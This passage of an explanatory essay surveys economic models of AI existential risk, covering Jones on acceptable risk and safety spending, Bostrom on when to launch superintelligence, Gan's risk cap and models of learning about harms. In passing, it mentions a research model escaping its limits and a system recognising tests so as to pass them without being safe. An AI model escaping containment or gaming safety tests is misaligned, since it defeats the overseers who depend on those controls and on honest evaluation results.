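In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of one person in ten, because each person's chance of dying is 10 percent either way. He acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view would imply lower limits on acceptable risk.

There is good reason to fear extinction more than a disaster that leaves survivors, who can have children and rebuild the population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, but the population eventually recovered. Jones's model misses this difference because it keeps births proportional to the number of people alive, so a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller forever. Growiec and Prettner add that evolution may have made people more wary of a danger that threatens everyone at once than of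 an equal danger to each person separately.

The evidence about γ is also indirect. Economists estimate it from ordinary decisions, such as how people spread their spending over time, and most of the estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite are above 1. But how someone saves for retirement reveals little about what chance of human extinction they would accept for a bigger pension. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

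Jones also acknowledges that the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". The choice between them matters a great deal, because at γ = 1 a 1 percent risk leads to 40 years of AI and a 2 percent risk leads to none. His second model calculates the highest acceptable risk without assuming what the actual risk is. People still have to estimate the actual risk themselves to compare it with that limit.

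Jones also assumes that a single planner makes the decision by adding up everyone's welfare. In reality, a few companies and governments decide, and he told SIEPR that the people who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

Two other simplifications favor running the AI. Tom Houlden (2024) removes both in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post about Jones's paper. In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. Houlden lets it grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI isn't running, which weakens the case for running it because people can get richer without the AI's risk. With γ just above 1, 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, the AI is no longer worth switching on at all.

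In Jones's model, AI also never becomes safer, although he notes that it may be best to wait until people have reduced the risk as far as they can. Houlden supposes that a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and that AI then brings growth of 30 percent. The pause raises expected welfare only if γ is low, and even then only if people discount the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. At best, it adds about 3 percent to the value of the future. When γ is high, people would run the AI only briefly, so there is little risk for a pause to reduce.

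Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause. If safety research lowers the yearly risk by about 10 percent for each year of the pause, five years cut it from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and thirteen years cut it to 0.27 percent. He at first concluded that a pause was worthwhile only when safety research was fast and either γ or the discount rate was low. In 2025 he reported a mistake in the code, and in the corrected version a pause is worthwhile in more cases. The safety research would also cost money.

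### How much to spend on prevention

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and that there is a 1 percent risk it kills everyone within the next decade or so. This estimate is conservative compared with the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

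If a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American GDP, which is about $85,000 a person. The amount is less extreme than it sounds, because the money protects all the years a person has left and people could spread the payments over a decade or two. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of them, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

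The $100,000 is probably somewhat too high. A worker who gives up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death will barely notice the loss. At the same rate, she would have to give up $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, and the last thousand dollars would hurt much more than the first. Few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death.

Jones's model allows for this. People spend a share *s* of their income on safety for ten years, and then either the catastrophe happens or it doesn't. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much satisfaction as the extra safety is worth, which gives

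*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. Jones puts V at 180, which is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000 in 2023. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

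For his main estimate, he assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

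But the main estimate fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In Jones's model this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count ten years of sacrifice as one. If it counted all ten, people should spend nothing under his main assumptions, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The same problem would affect the 8.1 percent figure. The paper was an early draft, which Jones labeled version 0.5.

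The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on that model, and it leads to a more useful test. Spending 1 percent of GDP for one year costs about $850 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by more than about 1 in 12,000. Jones's main assumptions imply a smaller reduction, but they may understate how much the first dollars would reduce the risk. If a few cheap precautions, such as better security around the most capable models, would remove much of the danger, spending on them could easily pass the test even though spending 15.8 percent of GDP would not.

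Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* makes a similar case for prevention without Jones's model. It covers nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI, and counts only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. It starts from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered diseases and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one.

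Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 percent a decade. Since 5 billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, an average person's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9 × 1.85 percent, or about 1 percent a decade. For Americans, this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Ord's figures are judgments, and the one for AI, which makes up more than half of the total, is the most speculative. Even if AI posed no risk, the same calculation would still give a risk of about 0.45 percent a decade. The calculation also assumes that risk is spread evenly over time, which Shulman and Thornley acknowledge is a weakness, because the worst years for AI and engineered diseases may be more than a decade away.

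Suppose a set of precautions lowered the risk over the next decade by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. At $10 million a life, the reduction would be worth $10,000 to each American, or more than $3 trillion nationwide. Shulman and Thornley list some candidates, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, and stricter safety in laboratories. It is hard to know whether these would cut the total risk by a tenth, but they could achieve much less than that and still be worth billions.

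Many people who worry about extinction appeal instead to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not use this argument, since it could require people today to make extreme sacrifices for a minuscule reduction in risk. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people pay only for protection that is worth the price to them. That standard would not justify much spending on refuges to help civilization recover after a disaster, because refuges would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley still want governments to fund refuges, but only as much as people today are willing to pay out of concern for future generations.

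## When to go ahead: safety gained and lives lost by waiting

A government that delays a technology to make it safer also delays its benefits. If the technology would cure diseases, some patients it could have saved will die during the delay. Whether the delay is justified depends on how quickly it makes the technology safer and on whose lives count.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this trade-off for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. He concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His conclusion surprised readers who knew him as one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

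He points out that the world without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, old age and other causes, and everyone else will die within decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. The surgery may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Such a patient may sensibly accept a large risk, or wait a while if a more skillful surgeon is on the way.

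The comparison works only if humanity is in the patient's position. Everyone alive today will die, but humanity can continue through later generations. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts people whose existence depends on the choice.

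### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and half the world's people are older than about 30, which leaves the average person roughly 40 more years. He supposes superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

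If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This is the earlier break-even formula, with 40 for the status quo, 1,400 for success and 0 for catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The result also depends on the choice being now or never. A patient who would accept a 97 percent risk if the operation were available only today should wait if a much better surgeon were coming next year.

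Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody controls the launch date the way he assumes in his models, and trying to change it would have other effects.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that safety research lowers the risk of launching, P, at a steady rate *k*, so that after *t* years

P = P₀ × e^(−*kt*),

where P₀ is the risk today. Meanwhile people die of other causes at a yearly rate *m*. Bostrom's full model also counts the years that people enjoy before the launch, but 9 or 10 years matter little next to 1,400, and leaving them out gives a simpler rule. A person alive today then wants the best chance of living until the launch and surviving it, which is

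e^(−*mt*) × (1 − P).

Waiting a little longer brings a chance *m* of dying first, and so of missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. The cost is *m* × (1 − P). The gain is *k* × P, the amount by which the risk falls. People should wait while the gain is larger than the cost and launch when the two are equal, which gives

P = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

With 40 years of life remaining, *m* is 1/40, or 0.025. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and *k* is 0.1, so the risk falls by just under 10 percent of its current level each year. Under the rule, the launch should come when the risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent, which takes about 9 years. A person alive today then has a 64 percent chance of living to benefit, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch and 57 percent for a launch after 20 years. Also counting the years people live before the launch lengthens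 the wait by only three or four months.

Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent. If *k* is 1, the risk falls by almost two thirds every year, and it is best to wait about 3 years, until the risk is 2.4 percent. If *k* is 0.01, any risk up to 71 percent is acceptable under the rule, so people should launch at once. A long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low enough, and waiting achieves too little when progress is very slow. At this initial risk, the best wait is never much longer than 9 years, whatever the rate of progress. It can be longer if the technology starts out more dangerous, and is 23 years when the initial risk is 90 percent and *k* is 0.01.

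These waits are probably too short, even for people who care only about those now alive. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the current number of about 170,000 a day. This rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. At the current rate of about 0.75 percent, the 9-year wait would become nearly 20. The best wait is between 9 and 20 years, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

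### Counting people who are not yet born

On the impersonal view, the main concern is humanity's survival. Each death during the wait is still a loss, but later generations can enjoy the technology when it arrives, unless humanity goes extinct first. So *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than the technology wipes out humanity. Suppose this is 0.1 percent, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration. With *k* at 0.1, the rule is now to launch when the risk falls to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes about 39 years.

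The table compares the three launch dates, with *k* at 0.1 and an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to benefit | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

On both the person-affecting view and the impersonal view, waiting is better than launching at once. But waiting 39 years instead of 9 raises humanity's chance of survival by 16 percentage points and lowers a living person's chance of benefiting by 27 points. The two views differ even more when safety research is slow. With *k* at 0.01, it is best to launch today on the person-affecting view and to wait about 170 years on the impersonal view, so two people could disagree by that much even if they agreed on every probability.

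Bostrom himself made the best-known impersonal case for caution in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", which argues that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should care much more about safety than speed. A civilization spread across many galaxies could contain so many people that each second of delay in reaching it would mean the loss of a vast number of potential lives. But such a civilization might also last for billions of years. If it would last for one billion, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of its value, and so would one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom still cites the paper as showing that very long delays could, in theory, be worth it if they make extinction less likely.

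The wait in the example is 39 years, much shorter than 10 million, because waiting is itself dangerous in the example. After 39 years, another year of safety research lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is no more than the chance that something else causes extinction during that year.

*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the impersonal view supports delay so strongly. It contrasts AI with a giant asteroid, which would kill everyone and prevent any later civilization. AI systems that replaced people might build a civilization of their own. If their lives were as valuable as human lives, human extinction might destroy much less of the future's value than the impersonal argument assumes. But nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences, so this would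 be a reckless reason for taking the risk.

### What moves the best date

Bostrom adds several complications to his model, including a discount rate of 3 percent. In the example with *k* at 0.1, this moves the best launch date from about 9.5 years to 11.6, because centuries of extra life count for less while dying soon is nearly as bad as before.

The wait is also shorter if the launch would make life better as well as longer. If life afterwards would be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years at the same discount rate, because people would rather not put off the improvement. Even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, they should still wait 3.4 years to improve their chance of reaching it.

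People may also value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling the rest of their life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a measure from research on health choices, by which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. This lowers the 97 percent threshold to 93 percent and makes the best waits somewhat longer. The measure assumes that the value of extra years falls more slowly than economists usually assume for extra consumption. It is hard to know whether it would hold for lives of 1,400 years, because nobody has ever had to make choices about them.

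The pace of safety research may also change over time. Bostrom expects moderate progress before a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use it to help with their work, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for another year or so, and then a long slowdown.

Suppose that the risk is 50 percent when the system is ready, and that *k*, the rate of safety progress, is 2 for the first six months and 0.05 after that. Under the rule, people should wait during those six months unless the risk is below 1.2 percent. By the end of that period, the risk has fallen to 18 percent. Progress then slows, which raises the acceptable risk to 33 percent, so the best time to launch is at six months, as soon as the fast progress ends.

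Bostrom advises developers to reach the ability to build superintelligence quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, developers should even speed up the first stage, because a year spent there improves safety less than a year spent in the pause.

This advice would be hard for developers to follow, because they would have to stop just when launching was most tempting. It also assumes that they can study the system safely, because in the model a catastrophe can happen only at launch. The incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September involved a research model, so a system can escape its limits before anyone decides to release it. If building and testing the system are dangerous, hurrying toward that stage is a worse idea than it appears in the model.

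The death rate could change too. Bostrom thinks that if doctors found a way to slow aging by 90 percent, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people would still be alive at the end. But AI just short of superintelligence might make wars or engineered diseases more likely, which would be a reason to wait less.

### Letting tests decide

In Bostrom's most realistic model, the launch date isn't fixed and the developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely, which makes the average 50 percent. They run a new test each time safety research has cut the risk by a fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time.

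Even a rough test like this is informative. If developers ran one before doing any safety work, a pass would lower the average risk from 50 to about 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent. They could then launch early if the system kept passing and hold it back if it kept failing. But the tests do not reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, and a system that could recognize a test might pass it without being safe. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

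### How a pause can make things worse

Even someone who wants a pause should care how it comes about. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Careless rules may create paperwork without making anything safer. An exemption for national security may move the work into military laboratories, where fewer outsiders can watch it. If computing power keeps improving while development stops, AI may advance dangerously fast when the pause ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent.

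He worries least about a leading company using some of its lead for extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are currently only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international one longer still, with a greater danger that it never ends or that enforcing it requires an oppressive state.

These are real dangers, but the list doesn't show how likely they are, and some depend on how people design the pause. A moratorium with an expiry date, for example, is less likely to become permanent. Bostrom also mentions that even an unsuccessful campaign could do some good, such as winning more money for safety research.

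### Objections to the surgery argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI, but he is appalled by the paper. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can tell critics that he was only working out what one view implies, while readers in government or industry take the conclusion as permission to hurry. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before Bostrom finishes the one without that restriction.

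Bostrom had already answered a similar objection in an online discussion of the paper. He said he doesn't accept the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixed view and is worth examining separately. He had meant to include the impersonal analysis but left it out because the paper was already long, and he admitted he might never write it. He added that several of his earlier papers had taken the impersonal view, and that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

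It is reasonable to study the interests of living people separately, but someone who also cares about future people cannot simply adopt the resulting answer, because even a little concern for them changes it a good deal. One reader tried a version of Bostrom's model in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with *k* at 0.1, that sacrifice would extend the wait from 9 years to about 19 and reduce the risk at launch from 20 percent to about 7. Around the best date for living people, waiting longer reduces their life expectancy fairly little and makes extinction much less likely.

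Häggström also doubts that most people want what they should want according to the model. He guesses that if offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would think the offer was crazy. He has no survey to support this, and people with a fatal illness might answer differently. Still, many people want their country, traditions or humanity to continue after they die, and counting only the years they live leaves that out.

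Bostrom considers what people want for their families. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That may be right for relatives who are already alive but, as Häggström replies, it doesn't cover people who care about generations not yet born. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

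Other readers found problems that arise even if only living people count. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could stand more generally for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, as in Jones's model, a 20 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 1.6 billion people. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 1.6 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries, so if the calculation can justify doing that, life expectancy cannot be the only thing that matters.

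A failed launch might also be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to enslave everyone else. Suppose people lived as long after a failure as after a success, and their lives were as bad as they would have been good after a success. The break-even risk would then be (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + 1,400), or just under 49 percent instead of 97 percent.

One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, although he admits that a breakthrough could make the best wait much longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. The objection is strong because ordinary research or specialized AI might deliver part of the benefit he credits to superintelligence.

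He also had defenders. One thought that people who favor a pause avoid facing the harm it would do to their own parents and friends, as well as to strangers. But this defender conceded that his own case for speed depended largely on the risk being low. That position is more cautious than the 97 percent threshold suggests, and it makes the dispute depend again on how dangerous the technology is.

### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

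A government that wants to regulate AI has to write its rules before it knows how well safety research works. The economist Li Gan examines two promises it might make. One is to keep the risk of catastrophe below a ceiling every month, and the other is to keep any delay short enough that a rival doesn't take the lead.

Gan takes his ceiling from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. According to Gan, the group proposes that outside assessors judge how much existential risk each leading company creates, and that the government cap that risk at, for example, 1 percent a month. The group also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows a delay of 12 months.

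If three companies each stayed at the cap of one percent a month for 30 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59 percent. Gan uses a looser cap of about 1.6 percent a month per company, which would allow a total of 77 percent. But a company that followed his plan would reach the cap only near the end.

His scenario begins when AI can do all of software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at practically everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries the 75 percent risk of catastrophe mentioned earlier. The danger in any month is

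hazard rate = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by about 0.69, the danger from every later system is cut in half.

Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final system would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers need to halve it almost six times. If they had all of the computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months in the scenario, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The 18 months of development and the 12 months of permitted delay give them 30 months. No plan can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 17/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the scenario assumes.

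Gan's plan comes close to this limit. Developers do only safety research for a year, then build the same series of systems at the original pace. By then computing power has quadrupled, so the work that once needed half of it now needs an eighth, and the rest still goes to safety research. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level the risk of catastrophe is the 8 percent mentioned earlier, and at the assumed productivity it is 2 percent.

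Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years. They would get none of this value in the first two years, because service would not start until month 30. A version with seven and a half months of initial research would reduce the five-year loss to 4 percent, but it keeps both promises only if safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes.

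The 13 percent figure overstates the loss from caution, because Gan doesn't discount the value of the services for the chance that a catastrophe ends them. As a rough correction, we can count the services only if humanity survives the whole period. Full speed then has a 25 percent chance of delivering their full value, while the plan has a 92 percent chance of delivering 87 percent of it, for an expected value of 80 percent. Even customers who care only about the services should therefore prefer the plan.

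Gan relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments and also assumes that companies obey the rules, computing power keeps growing while they wait, and the danger ends when the final system is complete.

The most doubtful assumption may be that lessons from today's systems will protect people from much stronger ones. Amodei denied that lessons from the systems of 2023 would do so. If half of that knowledge became useless as systems grew more capable, Gan's plan would work only if safety research were more productive than his scenario assumes.

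The same assumption affects when to pause. Bostrom favors a late pause, when researchers have the real system to study. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge faded, the best time to start would be after 9 months, but waiting until then would only lower the risk from 30 to 27 percent. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a government that waited for the ideal moment could easily miss it.

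If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's examples, slowing down raises that risk by 5 percentage points because people spend longer with dangerous systems and learn nothing that protects them.

The speed of safety research also determines how much the disagreement about future generations matters. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of the later danger, which is close to a *k* of 1 in the timing rule. At that speed and an initial risk of 50 percent, someone who counts only living people should wait about 3 years, and someone who takes the impersonal view should wait about 6. Both could support a one-year delay now and debate a longer one later. If *k* were 0.01, the person who counts only living people would want to launch today, so the two would disagree about even a one-year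 delay.

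## Irreversible harm and the value of learning first

Safety research makes waiting worthwhile by lowering a known risk. Waiting can also help people find out whether a technology is dangerous. If they expect to know more next year and couldn't undo the harm from going ahead now, going ahead can be premature even when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.

The economists Arrow and Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. A company that floods a valley behind a dam can't bring the valley back if botanists later discover that a plant there would have cured a disease. If the company waits for the botanists, it can still build the dam afterwards. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, or quasi-option value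 in much of this literature. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it arises only when uncertainty and irreversibility come together with a chance to learn more.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 percent chance that adopting it causes an irreversible loss of 80. Adopting it now is worth

2 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 4.

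This is better than nothing, so the technology passes a simple benefit test. But suppose research will reveal by the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful. People who wait get nothing in the first period and then adopt the technology only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8.

By waiting, people give up a benefit of 10 in the first period and an expected 2 in the second, since they would forgo the technology's benefits if it turned out to be harmful. In return, they avoid an expected loss of 16. With these benefits and this probability, adopting now passes the simple test whenever the possible loss is below 100, but waiting is better whenever it is above 60. If the possible loss is between 60 and 100, people should therefore wait even though the technology passes the test.

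The answer changes if people can stop the harm. Suppose a harmful technology does 40 of damage in each period of use, and people can give it up after the first. Adopting now brings 10 of benefit and an expected 8 of damage in the first period. In the second, people continue only if the technology is safe, so the expected benefit is 8 and there is no damage. The expected net benefit over both periods is 10, which is more than waiting would bring.

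Even when the harm is irreversible, waiting isn't always right. In the original example, research raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8, so the option value is 8. Adopting now is worth 4, so waiting is only 4 better. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused a critic of confusing these two quantities. Waiting can be worse than adopting now even though the option value is never negative. If the technology would save patients who will otherwise die in the first period, those deaths are irreversible too, and the first-period benefit has to include preventing them. If that benefit were 15 instead of 10, adopting now would be worth 9 and waiting would still be worth 8.

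### When time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may have disastrous uses. If it does, a disaster eventually reveals them, and every industry still using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some industries can't switch back. A school system, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

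If the harm from a dangerous technology would become apparent at a rate of 5 percent a year, each year without visible harm is weak evidence that the technology is safe. A 20 percent probability of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after 40. In the model, people learn equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread.

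An industry should adopt the new technology when the extra output this year is greater than

μ × λ × η × loss.

Here μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disastrous technology reveals itself, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The loss is the total value the industry would forfeit if it couldn't switch back. With μ at 20 percent, λ at 5 percent and η at one half, an industry that might lose 100 should adopt the technology only if it gains more than 0.5 a year.

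Industries that would do little damage should therefore adopt first, and others should follow as μ falls. In the paper's example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, then by the paper's formula the first industries adopt after about 18 years, half have adopted by year 35, and the rest by about year 43.

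If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. People should adopt a better technology more slowly partly because the damage grows with its capability. Damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent has a present value of $71, while damage that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of $500. Delay also gives up a smaller share of the total benefits when most of them lie far in the future. The first year's output is 1.4 percent of the technology's total value at the slower growth rate and 0.2 percent at the faster one.

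This result holds only if the damage is greater than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Even with large damage, the faster-growing technology gets its first users after about 9 years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old technology sooner.

The long waits also depend on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, so early delay loses nothing. If the new one were twice as good from the beginning, the same formula implies that about a quarter of industries would adopt it immediately at the slower growth rate, and about 4 percent at the faster one. Faster growth would still favor caution, but many people would have no reason to wait decades. Both growth rates are also far below the 10 percent that Jones considers. The model cannot handle growth above the discount rate, because the technology's value would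 be infinite.

In the model, private firms adopt too early because they count only part of the damage they might do. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI that floods its site with disinformation, so it might adopt among the first when it should be among the last. A tax on each industry equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would correct both mistakes, but a single tax for all industries can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk industries may use the technology freely while the most dangerous uses have to wait.

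### When only use reveals the danger

Economists were already arguing in the 1980s about whether people could learn what a natural area was worth without developing it. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that a company usually has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast to be worth extracting, but biologists can study whether wild plants have medical uses without anyone building on the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought the plant example was more typical of environmental disputes, though they accepted that needing to drill to learn about the oil strengthens the argument for some development.

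Suppose that, in the original example, only using the technology can reveal the harm. People who wait then learn nothing. In the second period they would face a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 16, so they would never adopt. Waiting is therefore worth 0, which is less than the 4 from adopting now.

A small trial is better than either. At one-tenth scale, the technology yields 1 in the first period and carries an expected loss of 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the trial reveals whether the technology is harmful, people can expand it when it is safe and stop when it isn't. The trial is worth

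1 − 1.6 + 0.8 × 10 = 7.4,

which is almost as much as learning from research without using the technology at all.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks much learning about AI is of this kind. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that when regulators learn from real-world use, this generally favors faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner. A 2024 version of the paper identifies exactly where he differs from Acemoglu and Lensman. If μ is the probability of harm before a period and *s* is the chance that a harmful technology would reveal itself during it, then the probability after a quiet period is

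μ(1 − *s*) / (μ(1 − *s*) + 1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman make *s* depend only on elapsed time, while Gans defines it as the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. Both papers consider irreversible harm, and both treat a period without harm as evidence that the risk is lower. Their recommendations differ mainly because of what *s* depends on.

Take the version of the example with 40 of damage in each period of use. If nobody could learn anything, people should adopt only when the probability of harm is below 10/40, or 25 percent. If full use reveals the harm and people can then stop, they should adopt at any probability up to 40 percent, since what they learn is worth an expected loss in the first period. (The 2024 version prints a formula that gives a higher limit, but its own derivation leads to 40 percent.)

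If people can't stop using the technology once they adopt it, the best plan in Gans's model is more cautious. At a 20 percent probability of harm, the best plan is to start at two thirds of full scale, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full adoption. At 28 percent, adopting with no prospect of learning would do more harm than good, but starting at a little over two fifths of full scale is slightly better than never starting.

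The table gives Gans's general results. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| What reveals the harm | If people can stop using the technology | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| Time or laboratory research | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

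Which row applies depends on the harm. Laboratories can test drugs and building materials quite well, but Gans doubts that they can predict how people will respond to AI. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but still change how millions of people behave.

He writes mostly about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which leave people able to respond. In his model, full use always reveals the danger, and a planner then acts on what she has learned. After human extinction there would be no planner, so the case for learning through widespread use doesn't extend to that risk. His magazine article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) similarly proposes that a regulator first choose between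 immediate release and a restricted test, then use any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may not know whether time or use will reveal more about a technology's harms. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both, and for harms that appear only when the two are combined. Workers who breathed asbestos, for example, often fell ill decades later, so a short trial would have missed the danger however many people took part.

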